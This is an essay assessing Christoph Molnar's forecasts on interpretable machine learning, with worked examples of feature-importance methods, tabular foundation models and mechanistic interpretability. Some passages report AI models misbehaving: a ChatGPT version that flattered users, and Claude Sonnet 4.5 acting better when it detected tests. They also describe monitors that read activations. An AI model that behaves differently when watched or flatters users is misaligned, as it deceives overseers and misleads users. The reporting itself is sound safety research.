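# Christoph Molnar's predictions on the future of machine learning interpretability

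## What Molnar predicted, and from what premises

Machine learning is a way of building programs that learn from examples to make predictions. A bank, for instance, can train a model on past borrowers' records to estimate whether a new applicant will repay. The most accurate models are often too large for anyone to follow, so researchers in interpretable machine learning look for ways to make their predictions understandable. The field began growing quickly around 2015.

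Christoph Molnar, a statistician, wrote *Interpretable Machine Learning*, one of the field's best-known textbooks. According to Molnar's *Books*, it began in 2017 as a side project. It grew into a doctorate at LMU Munich, completed in 2022 with *Model-agnostic interpretable machine learning*. The book's third edition came out in March 2025. The book is mainly about tabular data, such as a table with one row per borrower and one column per fact about the borrower. In the preface, Molnar (2019) told readers to expect less on images and language.

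The book ends with a chapter of forecasts, titled "A Look into the Crystal Ball" in 2019 and *The Future of Interpretability* in the third edition. Molnar calls the chapter "a subjective guess" and gives no dates or probabilities, so anyone checking a forecast has to decide what would count as it coming true.

### The terms

Suppose the bank's model uses four features (input variables): income, debts, years in the current job and number of credit cards. The model is a function *f*, and *f*(income, debts, years, cards) is the estimated probability that an applicant will default.

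If *f* is a short decision tree ("reject when debts exceed half of income and the applicant has held the job for under a year"), it is intrinsically interpretable, because a loan officer can read it and know how it will treat every applicant. An *f* that averages the results of 800 such trees is a black-box model, since the officer could read every tree and still not know why *f* rejected a particular applicant.

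A post hoc method explains a model after it has been trained. For example, the bank can enter the same applicant twice, changing only the income from 30,000 to 40,000, and compute *f*(40,000, …) − *f*(30,000, …). This method is also model-agnostic because it needs only inputs and outputs, so the bank could replace the 800 trees with a neural network and run the same check. Counting how many of the 800 trees use income is also post hoc, but it is model-specific because it only applies to models with trees.

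### The premises

Molnar derives the forecasts from three premises. The first, digitization, is that all interesting information will end up in digital form, because sensors, storage and computers are cheap and new business models create incentives for it. The second, automation, is that people will automate any task that a machine can do more cheaply over time, as they did with weaving and the sale of train tickets. The third, misspecification, is that people cannot state a goal together with all its constraints.

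Most of the argument rests on misspecification, which Molnar illustrates with a genie who takes wishes literally. When someone wishes to be the richest person in the world, the currency they hold crashes, and when someone wishes for world peace, the genie kills all humans. A more realistic example is the corporation, whose simple goal is to earn money for its shareholders. Nobody wants it to poison rivers or kill people to earn that money, but the goal as stated does not rule that out, so societies have had to add laws, sanctions, compliance procedures and labor unions.

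In machine learning, the gap has several causes. Training minimises a loss function, which measures how wrong the predictions are, and anything the loss function leaves out has no influence on the result. The data may come from a biased population or contain measurement errors, and conditions may change between training and use. The bank in the example wants lending that is profitable, lawful and fair, but it can only give the computer a table of past customers and an instruction to predict default. The table excludes applicants the bank turned away in earlier years.

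Molnar then argues that digitization drives automation, that automation conflicts with imperfectly stated goals, and that interpretation methods partly mediate this conflict. He seems to mean that a model pursues the goal it was given, and an explanation lets people see what the model is actually doing, compare that with what they wanted, and close the gap.

The claim about seeing is well supported. In the third edition's *Introduction*, Molnar describes a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, and a whale detector that relied on artifacts in the audio files. Neither flaw lowered the score on the test data, so someone had to inspect the model to find it.

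Seeing that a goal is wrong does not close the gap. If the bank learns that its model relies heavily on the number of credit cards, somebody still has to judge whether that is acceptable, have the authority to withdraw the model, and know what to train in its place. Molnar's own corporation example supports this. Laws, sanctions and unions restrain a company because they can impose costs on it, but publishing an accurate account of how the company poisons the river does not make the river cleaner. Similarly, in one of the short stories that opened the 2019 book, two investigators take apart an automatic morphine pump to learn why it gave a patient many times the lethal dose. They may well find the cause, but only after the patient has died.

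*On optimism for interpretability*, by Goodfire, a company with an interest in the subject, describes a real case. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, even though expert testers had flagged beforehand that the model's behavior felt "off". The testers had no explanation for this impression, and Goodfire uses the case to argue for better debugging tools, which might have turned it into something an engineer could act on. That is plausible, but the case also shows that an organisation can receive a warning in time and go ahead anyway.

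The explanation may also be wrong. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explanations of black-box models are often unreliable and can mislead, whereas an inherently interpretable model provides a faithful explanation, one that accurately describes what the model computes. A bank that trusts an unfaithful explanation may wrongly conclude that its model matches its goal.

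All of this is consistent with Molnar's claim, which is qualified by the word "partially". But it does make interpretation a diagnostic aid whose value depends on who receives the diagnosis and when. Asking the genie how he intends to grant the wish would help a great deal, provided one asks before he starts and can still take the wish back.

### The forecasts and their wording

The third edition has eight forecasts. The opening three concern machine learning in general:

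1. "Machine learning will grow up slowly but steadily."
2. "Machine learning will fuel a lot of things."
3. "Interpretability tools catalyze the adoption of machine learning."

The other five concern interpretability itself:

4. "The focus will be on model-agnostic interpretability tools."
5. "Machine learning will be automated and, with it, interpretability."
6. "We do not analyze data, we analyze models."
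7. "The data scientists will automate themselves."
8. "Robots and programs will explain themselves."

Molnar has been revising these predictions since 2018. He added the chapter in version 0.4, on 23 May 2018, according to the book's changelog. An undated early web text survives in two parts, *The Future of Machine Learning* and an older *The Future of Interpretability*. Its wording predates version 1.0, which Molnar released on 21 February 2019 after what the changelog calls "extensive proofreading and polishing". A second edition followed on 4 March 2022, and the current text dates from 13 March 2025, in *Interpretable Machine Learning (Third Edition)* (Molnar, 2025).

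| Subject | Early web text (2018 or early 2019) | Version 1.0 (February 2019) | Third edition (March 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What machine learning will fuel | "(almost) everything" | "a lot of things" | "a lot of things" |
| The visible trend | "complete automation of model fitting" | "automation of model training" | "automation of model training" |
| A correctly trained model is | "the best possible approximation to reality" | "a very good approximation of reality" | "a very good approximation of reality" |
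| Data scientists will automate themselves | "out of the job" | "out of the job" | "out of larger parts of their job" |
| Interpretability "could boost machine intelligence research" | included | included | absent |

Molnar did nearly all the softening within the first nine months, so "a very good approximation" looks more like a statistician's revision of a bold draft than a retreat in the face of later evidence. He changed little after that. Data scientists now keep part of their job, which is a smaller concession than it sounds because the forecast always covered only "many analysis and prediction tasks". He also removed a ninth forecast, in which he imagined that research on how machines can explain themselves would improve the understanding of intelligence and help people build intelligent machines. The chapter gives no reason for either change.

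More surprisingly, the 2025 chapter does not mention large language models, the text-predicting networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the book's contents list has no chapter on them. Molnar certainly knew about them, since the newsletter *Mindful Modeler*, which Molnar writes, ran a piece about language models and "the silent takeover of decisions" on 8 April 2025, less than four weeks after the third edition appeared. The book's forecasts still reflect 2018 thinking about predictions from tabular data, which affects how well the general forecasts hold up.

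### The general forecasts, tested

Molnar expected slow growth because of how companies worked internally. They opened "AI labs" and hired data scientists, who then waited for months because the data did not exist in the required form. Highly paid specialists spent their days on Excel calculations and database queries. These observations fit a little awkwardly with the premise that people automate whatever is cheaper to automate. The premise can account for idle data scientists only if reorganising a company is itself a large cost.

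The forecast would come true if the share of organisations that routinely use machine learning rose steadily, without a sudden jump. It has been wrong about consumer AI, which did not spread "slowly". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in 2026 more than a billion people use AI. Chatbots could spread that fast because they avoid the bottleneck Molnar described. Their users don't need a table of past cases, a data scientist or a project to integrate a model into a business process. The forecast may still be right for the kind of machine learning Molnar had in mind, where a company trains a predictor on its own records. The 2025 text repeats the complaints of 2018 almost word for word, which could mean that little has changed in companies or only that Molnar didn't revise the paragraph.

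Molnar also expected machine learning to become much easier to use, and that prediction has held up well, even for tabular data. Molnar is now writing a book about tabular foundation models. These networks are pretrained on many tables and can make predictions on a new one without further training or tuning.

Molnar's prediction that machine learning would "fuel a lot of things" is so modest that it could hardly be wrong. Molnar lists document processing, credit decisions, drug discovery, quality control on assembly lines, self-driving cars, diagnosis and translation, but says only that machine learning automates "parts of it". By that standard the forecast was close to true when it was published, since Molnar was already using a neural translation service to polish the book's English. The early wording, "(almost) everything", ran a real risk of being wrong.

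Molnar's reasoning behind it is easier to test. He expected people to formulate one task after another as a prediction problem and solve each with machine learning. Credit scoring works this way, but chatbots mostly do not, at least from the user's side, because developers train one large model to predict text and the user then describes a task in ordinary words. Prediction did become the common basis, but the work of formulating each task separately, which Molnar expected data scientists to do, often disappeared.

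Molnar's claim that interpretability tools catalyze the adoption of machine learning matters most for the rest of the chapter, because it provides the economic motive for the other developments he forecasts. The claim would come true if organisations that had refused machine learning adopted it once they could explain its predictions, or if organisations with such tools adopted it sooner than similar ones without them. Molnar's evidence is anecdotal. Many people had said that they did not use machine learning because they could not explain the models to others.

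Chatbots are a large counterexample to any general version of the claim. A billion people started using them without an explanation of how the models work. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, described finding out how the models operate as "a task of overriding importance", which suggests that the work is unfinished. A chatbot will give reasons for its output when asked, but those reasons may not reflect how it produced the output, and few users seem to have made adoption depend on whether they do. Most people were apparently satisfied that the output was useful and that they could judge much of it for themselves.

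Molnar limited his forecast to "many areas and sectors" and to people "who demand some transparency", whether for legal reasons, out of risk aversion or to gain insight into the problem. Explanation still matters in such places. Lenders in the United States, for example, must by law give rejected applicants the main reasons. In a 2023 survey that Molnar cites, scientists' top concern about machine learning was "more reliance on pattern recognition without understanding". This is weak evidence about adoption, because scientists can worry about a method and still use it. Molnar gives more direct evidence in the third edition, where he reports that many data scientists and statisticians use simpler models partly because they could not persuade a boss to accept a black box.

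This last anecdote supports only half of the forecast, that a lack of explanation holds black-box models back. It is also some evidence against the tools as a remedy, because by 2025 software for explaining any model had been free for years and the bosses were still saying no (though the conversations are undated and some may be old). The data scientists instead used a model simple enough to read, which is what Rudin recommends for high-stakes decisions. So where explanation is a condition of use, it can be met without any post hoc tool. To show that the tools were a catalyst, Molnar would need cases of banks or hospitals that moved from a readable model to a black box because an explanation method made the move acceptable, and he offers none. Even Goodfire, which has every reason to be optimistic, says only that tracing a model's answers "may be key" to deployment "in the future" for medical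 diagnostics and financial decisions.

Molnar has also changed his summary of the book. In 2019 he called the lack of explanations "a barrier to the adoption of machine learning", and the summary of the 2022 edition reproduced by appliedAI, a German AI organisation, has the same phrase. On the third edition's web page he instead writes of problems "ranging from trust issues to undetected bugs", which are problems for people who have already adopted machine learning. The forecast about the catalyst is still in the chapter, unchanged since 2019, but the new summary is a better argument for the tools, because so many models are already in use that finding out what is wrong with them is the more pressing need.

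## Will model-agnostic tools dominate?

Molnar predicts that model-agnostic tools will become "more dominant in the long term" because they are modular. With such tools, a bank can replace either its model or its explanation method without changing the other. Software can therefore apply the same explanation method to any model. Molnar concludes that model-agnostic methods "will scale much better" than the alternatives.

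"Scale" here could mean that a method works on trees, neural networks and future kinds of model without being rewritten, or that it stays practical to run as models get slower and tables get wider. Modularity guarantees only the first. It is more likely to slow a method down, because a method that ignores the model's structure has to get all its information from queries, and every query takes time.

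The forecast would come true if people produced most of their explanations with model-agnostic tools and continued to do so as new kinds of model arrived. In a short history of the field, Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) noted that many of the newest methods were model-agnostic, while others worked only on deep learning or tree ensembles.

### Three methods and what they cost

Permutation feature importance (PFI) measures how much a fixed model relies on one feature. The bank takes a test table of past borrowers whose outcomes it knows and computes the model's error. It then shuffles the income column, so that every borrower gets somebody else's income, and computes the error again. The rise in error is the importance of income. A single shuffle may be a fluke, so the bank repeats it *R* times and averages:

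$$\mathrm{PFI}_j=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}L\big(f,X^{(j,r)}\big)-L(f,X)$$

Here *L* is the error, *X* is the test table, and $X^{(j,r)}$ is the same table after the *r*-th shuffle of feature *j*. With four features and five shuffles each, the model has to process the test table 21 times.

Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) compares two models. The bank deletes the income column, trains a new model $f_{-j}$ without it, and checks how much worse the new model does:

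$$\mathrm{LOCO}_j=L(f_{-j},X_{-j})-L(f,X)$$

The two scores can differ widely when features are correlated. Suppose borrowers with large debts also tend to hold many credit cards. The existing model may rely heavily on the number of cards, in which case shuffling that feature greatly increases the model's error and PFI is high. A model trained without that feature can get nearly the same information from the debts, so LOCO is close to zero.

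Shapley values explain one prediction. Say the average applicant's estimated risk of default is 10%, and a particular applicant's is 30%. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the model has only two features. If the bank fixes the applicant's income and averages over other people's debts, the estimate is 16%. If it fixes the debts and averages over incomes, it is 20%. Income therefore adds 6 points when it comes first (from 10 to 16) and 10 points when it comes second (from 20 to 30), so its Shapley value is the average, 8 points. The same calculation gives debts 12 points, and the two values add up to the 20 points that needed explaining. With *p* features the general formula is

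$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

where *F* is the set of all features and *v*(*S*) is the average prediction when the bank fixes only the features in *S*. The trouble is the number of subsets. Prior Labs, the company behind the tabular foundation model TabPFN, gives the figures in its documentation: 1,024 subsets for 10 features and about a billion for 30.

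| Method | Extra rounds of training | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| PFI | none | 1 + *R* × *p* passes over the test table |
| LOCO | *p* | *p* + 1 passes over the test table |
| Exact Shapley values | none | up to 2^*p* subsets for every row explained, each averaged over many background rows |

Almost nobody evaluates all the subsets. The usual model-agnostic shortcut, KernelSHAP, evaluates a sample of them and fits a weighted linear regression to the results. The regression's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values.

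### Molnar's own test

Tabular foundation models are a fair test of Molnar's forecast because they did not exist when he first made it in 2018. He ran that test in March 2026. In *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models*, Molnar (2026) describes model-agnostic interpretability as a bet to which he had already devoted two books and a PhD. He hoped that methods which only manipulate inputs would stay useful longer than methods tied to one kind of model.

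Molnar used TabICL, a tabular foundation model, on a table of 1,000 rows, with 700 as training data and 300 for testing. The standard PFI function from the Python library scikit-learn ran without any changes. Molnar adds that it would have run just as well if the predictions had come from a person's gut feeling.

So the modular approach worked, but it was slow. The calculation took 104 seconds on a MacBook Air, far longer than a random forest (a model that averages many trees) would have needed. It required 26 passes, one for the original table and five shuffles for each of five features, at about four seconds per pass. A conventional model trains once and then predicts with little computation. A tabular foundation model takes longer to predict because it skips the training and, as Molnar explains in *The rise of tabular foundation models*, the user has to supply the whole training table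 again with every request for predictions. Computing Shapley values alongside every prediction means repeating this process many times.

Some of the computation is avoidable. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel and colleagues (2024) calculate that the computation per test row grows with the square of the number of training rows, divided by the number of test rows. Sending the original and shuffled tables in one call therefore roughly halves the computation per row, if the computer has enough memory.

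TabICL also narrows the speed gap between LOCO and PFI. On a random forest, LOCO took Molnar about ten times as long as PFI for the same feature. On TabICL the two took about the same time, because "retraining" just means another pass with one column missing. The random forest still needed much less computation overall, although Molnar points out that he did not tune its settings, and tuning would have added to the total.

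LOCO may soon be slower than PFI, however. TabPFN can store its intermediate results for a training table and reuse them, which speeds up methods that don't change the table, such as PFI. LOCO changes the table for every feature, so it can't reuse those results. Prior Labs gives this reason when it warns users that Shapley explanations that refit the model for every subset are "substantially slower" than those that don't.

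*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) takes a different shortcut by marking the left-out features as missing and having TabPFN predict from the rest. This method only works on models that accept missing values, so it is not fully model-agnostic.

### Speed from looking inside

The best-known method that trades generality for speed is TreeSHAP, which Scott Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018 for models made of decision trees. Many subsets of features lead down the same branches of a tree, so TreeSHAP follows all the subsets down together and counts how many reach each branch. This gives exact values without evaluating the subsets one at a time. The number of steps grows in proportion to the number of trees times the number of leaves times the square of the depth. For the bank's 800 trees, each with 64 leaves and a depth of six, that is about 1.8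 million basic steps, even if the model uses 30 features, which have about a billion subsets.

In the post about TabICL, Molnar wondered whether someone would build the equivalent for tabular foundation models, a "PFNshap". *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (Sena and Azevedo, 2026) presented one the same month, called ShapPFN. Its prediction is the sum of a baseline and one contribution for each feature. During training, Sena and Azevedo repeatedly pick a subset of features, replace the others with values from random rows, and penalise the network if the subset's contributions do not add up to the resulting average prediction. After enough training, the network produces contributions close to Shapley values in the same pass as the prediction.

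The paper reports average times over 14 datasets of 0.06 seconds for ShapPFN and 610 seconds for KernelSHAP. Dividing these averages gives a speedup of about 10,000, but three slow datasets account for nearly 90% of KernelSHAP's total. The paper's figure of "over 1000×" refers to the geometric mean of the speedups, 1,364, which is the fairer summary of results that ranged from 88 to 50,063. On the median dataset, KernelSHAP needed about two minutes to explain 50 rows. None of the tables had more than 11 columns, because KernelSHAP was too slow on wider ones, so the gap is probably larger on wider tables, where speed matters most.

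ShapPFN's explanations also agreed closely with KernelSHAP's (R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect), and training it to produce them did not reduce its accuracy. Sena and Azevedo measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. ShapPFN scored 0.848, the same as a similar small network trained without the explanations. The full-size TabPFN scored 0.872, and it is not yet known whether the method works as well at that size.

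This weakens the claim that model-agnostic methods scale better, if "scale" refers to the amount of computation required. It weakens the forecast as a whole less, because only the computation has become model-specific. The Shapley value is still defined in terms of inputs and outputs alone, and KernelSHAP is still the standard against which Sena and Azevedo check their faster method.

The evidence on what practitioners use is ambiguous in the same way. Sena and Azevedo describe SHAP as widespread in several sciences and cite work in drug discovery, agriculture and climate modeling. But SHAP includes both KernelSHAP, which works on any model, and TreeSHAP, which works only on trees, so its popularity doesn't show whether model-agnostic or model-specific tools are ahead. Prior Labs provides more detail, but only about what one vendor supports. PFI and partial dependence plots run on TabPFN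 without an adapter. For Shapley values, the company recommends its own adapter, which uses the stored training table. It advises customers of its cloud service against one of the generic SHAP tools, because explaining 1,000 rows would take about 2,000 requests and possibly more than 20 minutes. On tabular data, people seem to ask model-agnostic questions, as Molnar expected, and increasingly use model-specific code to answer them.

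### Language models

The same tools have mattered much less for chatbots. One can delete each word of a prompt in turn and measure how much the probability of the answer changes. This works reasonably well for a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, because the output is a single number that often depends on a few words. For a chatbot, a 1,000-word prompt and a 500-word answer would produce half a million scores, and each word of the answer also depends on the answer's earlier words. Even a high score for "contract" would explain little about why a chatbot gave bad legal advice.

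Many researchers therefore turned to the model's internals. In mechanistic interpretability, they hoped to reverse-engineer a network much as a programmer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. By January 2025 the field was big enough that *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) had authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities.

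A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers had hoped that each neuron, which produces one of these numbers, would stand for one concept. But they found neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d* and rewrites the activations *x* as a sum of a few of them:

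$$x\approx z_1d_1+z_2d_2+\dots+z_md_m$$

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises nonzero weights *z*, so only a few entries are active at once. Ideally, each entry corresponds to a concept a person can name. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in March 2025, then links these concepts into a step-by-step account of how the model answers one prompt. For example, when a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the trace might run from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

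In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in late 2025 that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse-engineering. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, whose reconstruction errors showed no sign of going away. Its prediction that classifiers built on them would cope better with unfamiliar data also proved mostly false. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, wrote in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but work less well than much simpler tools when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

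Both sources use the same example. In Anthropic's alignment tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehavior fell to 0%. The model had become much better at distinguishing tests from real use, and it behaved better in tests. Anthropic's researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on a prompt that looked like a test and on one that didn't. When they subtracted this difference while the model ran, misbehavior rose to about 8%. The researchers were far from fully understanding the model and didn't need to, but they did need access to its internals, because observing only inputs and outputs had given the wrong answer.

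Anthropic has since moved in a similar direction. Amodei had hoped for something like a highly accurate MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This is partly because the team worries about black-box monitoring, which means reading a model's outputs and written reasoning. It may catch less as newer models become able to solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. The team is therefore working on monitors that inspect activations directly, though these monitors are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defense.

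So researchers have lowered their ambitions for model-specific methods while their reasons for wanting such methods have become stronger. Not all of them have, though. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence and that most neurons were understandable all along. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the units examined had one main function and 2–4% remained unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

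Cammarata warns that these percentages depend on where the thresholds are set, and knowing what each neuron responds to is still far from knowing how neurons combine to produce an answer. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, adds that nobody outside the leading labs can tell whether the findings apply to those labs' closed models. OpenAI, at least, is interested. It has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, paid particular attention to Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

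Modularity also matters less here than it did in 2018, when Molnar was writing for people who might switch between trees, regressions and neural networks. Most large language models are variants of one design, the transformer, so researchers can reuse a method for studying internals on the next model, though they have to refit it. For example, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading out the concepts at a model's intermediate layers that can directly replace the older version. Being able to swap interpretation tools is half of the flexibility Molnar wanted, and this tool provides it without being model-agnostic.

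Still, much everyday testing of language models uses only their inputs and outputs. Anthropic's tools Petri and Bloom, for example, automatically test how a model behaves. Petri's second version added 70 scenarios and results for newer frontier models. A tester can run such a tool on any chatbot, including a competitor's, which illustrates Molnar's argument about modularity. People outside the labs often have no alternative, since they cannot see the internals of a closed model.

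This supports the forecast only to the extent that behavioral tests explain models. A test that only finds that a model deceives users in 3% of conversations describes the model without explaining it. But Google DeepMind also recommends looking for the smallest change to a prompt that stops the model from acting deceptively, which does explain something. This is the same kind of experiment as raising the loan applicant's income from 30,000 to 40,000. The forecast has failed for language models if "model-agnostic tools" means PFI, Shapley values and similar methods, but it has done fairly well if the term covers any method of studying a model by varying its inputs. However, the Sonnet 4.5 tests show how such a method can go wrong when a model reacts to being tested.

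### Rudin's objection

Rudin's case for readable models in high-stakes decisions counts against both model-specific and model-agnostic explanations. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be an equivalent model and could replace it. If the match is imperfect, the explanation is sometimes wrong, and the user can't tell when. Rudin also denies that readable models are necessarily less accurate. For example, a short list of rules about age, sex and prior offenses predicted whether defendants would be arrested again about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used for the same purpose.

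The argument about imperfect explanations is strongest against those that imitate the model, such as a small tree trained to copy a large network. PFI instead estimates how much shuffling a column raises the error, and that estimate can be accurate however complicated the model is. This is a decent defense of PFI as a way of checking a model, but it would not satisfy a rejected applicant, who wants to know about one decision. ShapPFN doesn't meet Rudin's standard either, because although anyone can read the final sum, a large network computes each term in it.

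Molnar replies in *The Future of Interpretability* that black-box models typically predict better in many domains, provided there is a lot of data. In the benchmark that Sena and Azevedo used, a random forest scored 0.851 on a credit dataset with 1,000 applicants, while a single decision tree scored 0.738. That difference is large enough to matter to a bank. But a single tree is a weak test of Rudin's position, which is about the best readable model that someone can build with care, and the benchmark includes no such model.

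Rudin's advice is currently hard to follow for language models. Google DeepMind reports some progress on inherently interpretable models but sees no sign that they will become efficient enough for frontier models.

Molnar concedes that intrinsically interpretable methods "will also have a place". The chapter suggests that place is small datasets, where, he writes, a readable model with good assumptions often predicts better than a black box. Tabular foundation models now compete there too, because their pretraining makes them strong on small tables. If they predict better there, accuracy will no longer be a reason for the bank to prefer a readable model, leaving Rudin's other point, that a loan officer can check one.

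## Analysing models in place of data, and automating the analysis

Molnar forecasts that "We do not analyze data, we analyze models", because black-box models can provide knowledge as well as predictions. If the bank's 800 trees predict default better than any model a loan officer can read, they probably capture something about borrowers that the readable models miss, and an analyst could learn it by querying the trees. Molnar also calls raw data "always useless", but admits to exaggerating on purpose, since a meaningful analysis requires a deep understanding of the data. The forecast would come true if researchers routinely queried flexible models to answer questions about the world that they would once have answered by fitting a regression.

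### The argument

*The Future of Interpretability* starts from the observation that statisticians already analyze models. When the bank uses Student's t-test to compare the incomes of borrowers who defaulted and borrowers who repaid, it assumes that incomes in each group follow a bell curve. A correlation coefficient is the slope of a straight line fitted to standardized data. Molnar says such assumptions are usually wrong, difficult to check and hard to automate, and that models without them typically predict better on large datasets. He concludes that analysts, who are querying a model either way, should query the one that predicts best.

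The gain in accuracy can be tiny, though. Molnar, Freiesleben and colleagues (2023), in *Relating the Partial Dependence Plot and Permutation Feature Importance*, predicted heart disease from a table of 918 patients. A random forest had an average squared error of 0.125, against 0.130 for logistic regression, a standard readable model. A researcher who chooses the forest here gives up readable coefficients for almost no improvement in accuracy. This result fits Molnar's concession that readable models often do well on small datasets.

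Molnar wants statisticians to rebuild their tools so that they work on black boxes. In a linear model, a feature's coefficient is the change in the prediction when the feature rises by one unit. The general version is the partial dependence plot (PDP). The bank sets every applicant's income to 30,000, leaves the other features alone and averages the predictions. It does the same for 31,000, 32,000 and so on, and plots the averages as a curve:

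$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}f\big(v,x^{(i)}_{-j}\big)$$

Here *v* is the chosen income and $x^{(i)}_{-j}$ stands for the other features of applicant *i*. For a linear model, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the coefficient of income.

Molnar's second translation, from the standardized coefficient to PFI, also works. If a linear model fitted by least squares has coefficient *b* for feature *j*, shuffling that feature raises the squared error by $2b^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_j)$ on average. This is the squared standardized coefficient times twice the variance of the target, so both measures rank the features in the same order.

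### Equally good models, different answers

The step from good prediction to knowledge is harder to defend. Suppose that *y* = 2*x*₁, where *x*₁ has mean 0 and variance 1, and that *x*₂ is an exact copy of *x*₁, as when a table stores the same debts in two columns. The following models all predict *y* perfectly.

| Model | PDP slope for *x*₁ | PFI of *x*₁ | LOCO of *x*₁ | Conditional PDP slope for *x*₁ |
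|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ + *x*₂ | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 2*x*₁ | 2 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 2*x*₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

After shuffling, the first model's prediction is off by the difference between a row's own *x*₁ and another row's, and the square of that difference averages 2. The second model's error is twice as large, so its squared error is four times as large. The third model doesn't use *x*₁, so shuffling it has no effect. The PFI of *x*₁ has no upper limit across models that predict perfectly. For example, 10*x*₁ − 8*x*₂ gives *x*₁ a PFI of 200. Statisticians call a set of models that predict about equally well a Rashomon set, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) describes a proposal to report a feature's importance across that set.

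PFI can even assign importance to a feature that has nothing to do with the target. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which *y* is pure noise, the columns *x*₁ and *x*₂ are identical, and the model is *x*₁ − *x*₂. The model always predicts zero, which is the best possible prediction. Shuffling *x*₁ breaks the cancellation and raises the error from 1 to 3.

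LOCO gives the same answer for every model in the table, but a reader who sees zeros for both features may conclude that neither matters. *iLOCO* (2025) proposes also removing both features together. Here that raises the error by 4, and subtracting this from the sum of the two separate scores gives −4. A strongly negative value indicates features that matter but can substitute for each other.

Exact copies are an extreme case, but milder forms of the problem are common. Ewald and colleagues trained a random forest on 731 days of bike rentals that explained 90% of the variance in the test data. PFI and LOCO both ranked temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of the records among the six most important features, but in different orders.

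The last column of the table uses a conditional PDP, which averages predictions only over rows that have the chosen value of *x*₁. A row with *x*₁ = 1 also has *x*₂ = 1, so every model in the table predicts 2 for it. The ordinary PDP also pairs *x*₁ = 1 with other values of *x*₂, combinations that never occur in the data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) makes the same point about features with a correlation of 0.85. It suggests that tree models are less affected because their predictions stay within the range of values they learned, but its experiments did not test that explanation directly.

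Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both kinds of answer are legitimate, and they compare two versions of the Shapley value. For the model 2*x*₁ and a row where both features equal 1, the "interventional" version gives *x*₁ both points, which is true to the model because the model ignores *x*₂. The "observational" version gives each feature 1 point, because knowing either one is enough to predict *y*. This version is true to the data and gives the same result for all three models.

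A rejected loan applicant needs the interventional version, since changing a feature that the model ignores won't change the decision. Chen and colleagues tested this on real loan data by setting each applicant's top-ranked features to their average values, and the predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. The bank's own model calculated the risk, however, so the test could hardly have favored the observational version. The observational version is better for a biologist looking for the genes that affect a drug response. In an experiment with real gene measurements from leukemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the observational ranking found more of the 40.

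Molnar's slogan leaves out this choice. Analyzing a model with the default tools gives information about the model. Learning about the data requires different tools and some knowledge of how the features depend on each other.

### Inference from a black box

Molnar has done much to repair the argument. In *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) distinguish auditing a model from using it for science. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or rules, while a scientist trusts it and wants to learn from it. The scientist should therefore start with a precise question about the world and check whether even a perfect predictor could answer it. If it could, the scientist finds a calculation that would extract the answer from the perfect predictor, applies it to the real model, and estimates the error.

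Their example is a researcher who wants to know how Portuguese pupils' language grades relate to their mathematics grades. A perfect predictor of mathematics grades, combined with how the other features vary with the language grade, would answer this, and the conditional PDP calculates the answer from the two. For a neural network trained on all the available features, the curve rises clearly between language grades of 8 and 17 (out of 20). Few pupils have grades outside that range, and the confidence bands there are wide. The curve also shows only an association, not that better language teaching would raise mathematics grades.

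The confidence bands come from work that Molnar and colleagues published in 2023. They treat a partial dependence plot or permutation feature importance as an estimate of what the same calculation would give on the true relationship. To see how much the estimate depends on the training sample, they train the model about 15 times on resampled data and measure how much the results vary. On the heart disease data, cholesterol ranked near the top for importance in a single forest. In the average over 15 forests, sex and an exercise measurement ranked above it, and only two features had intervals that excluded zero.

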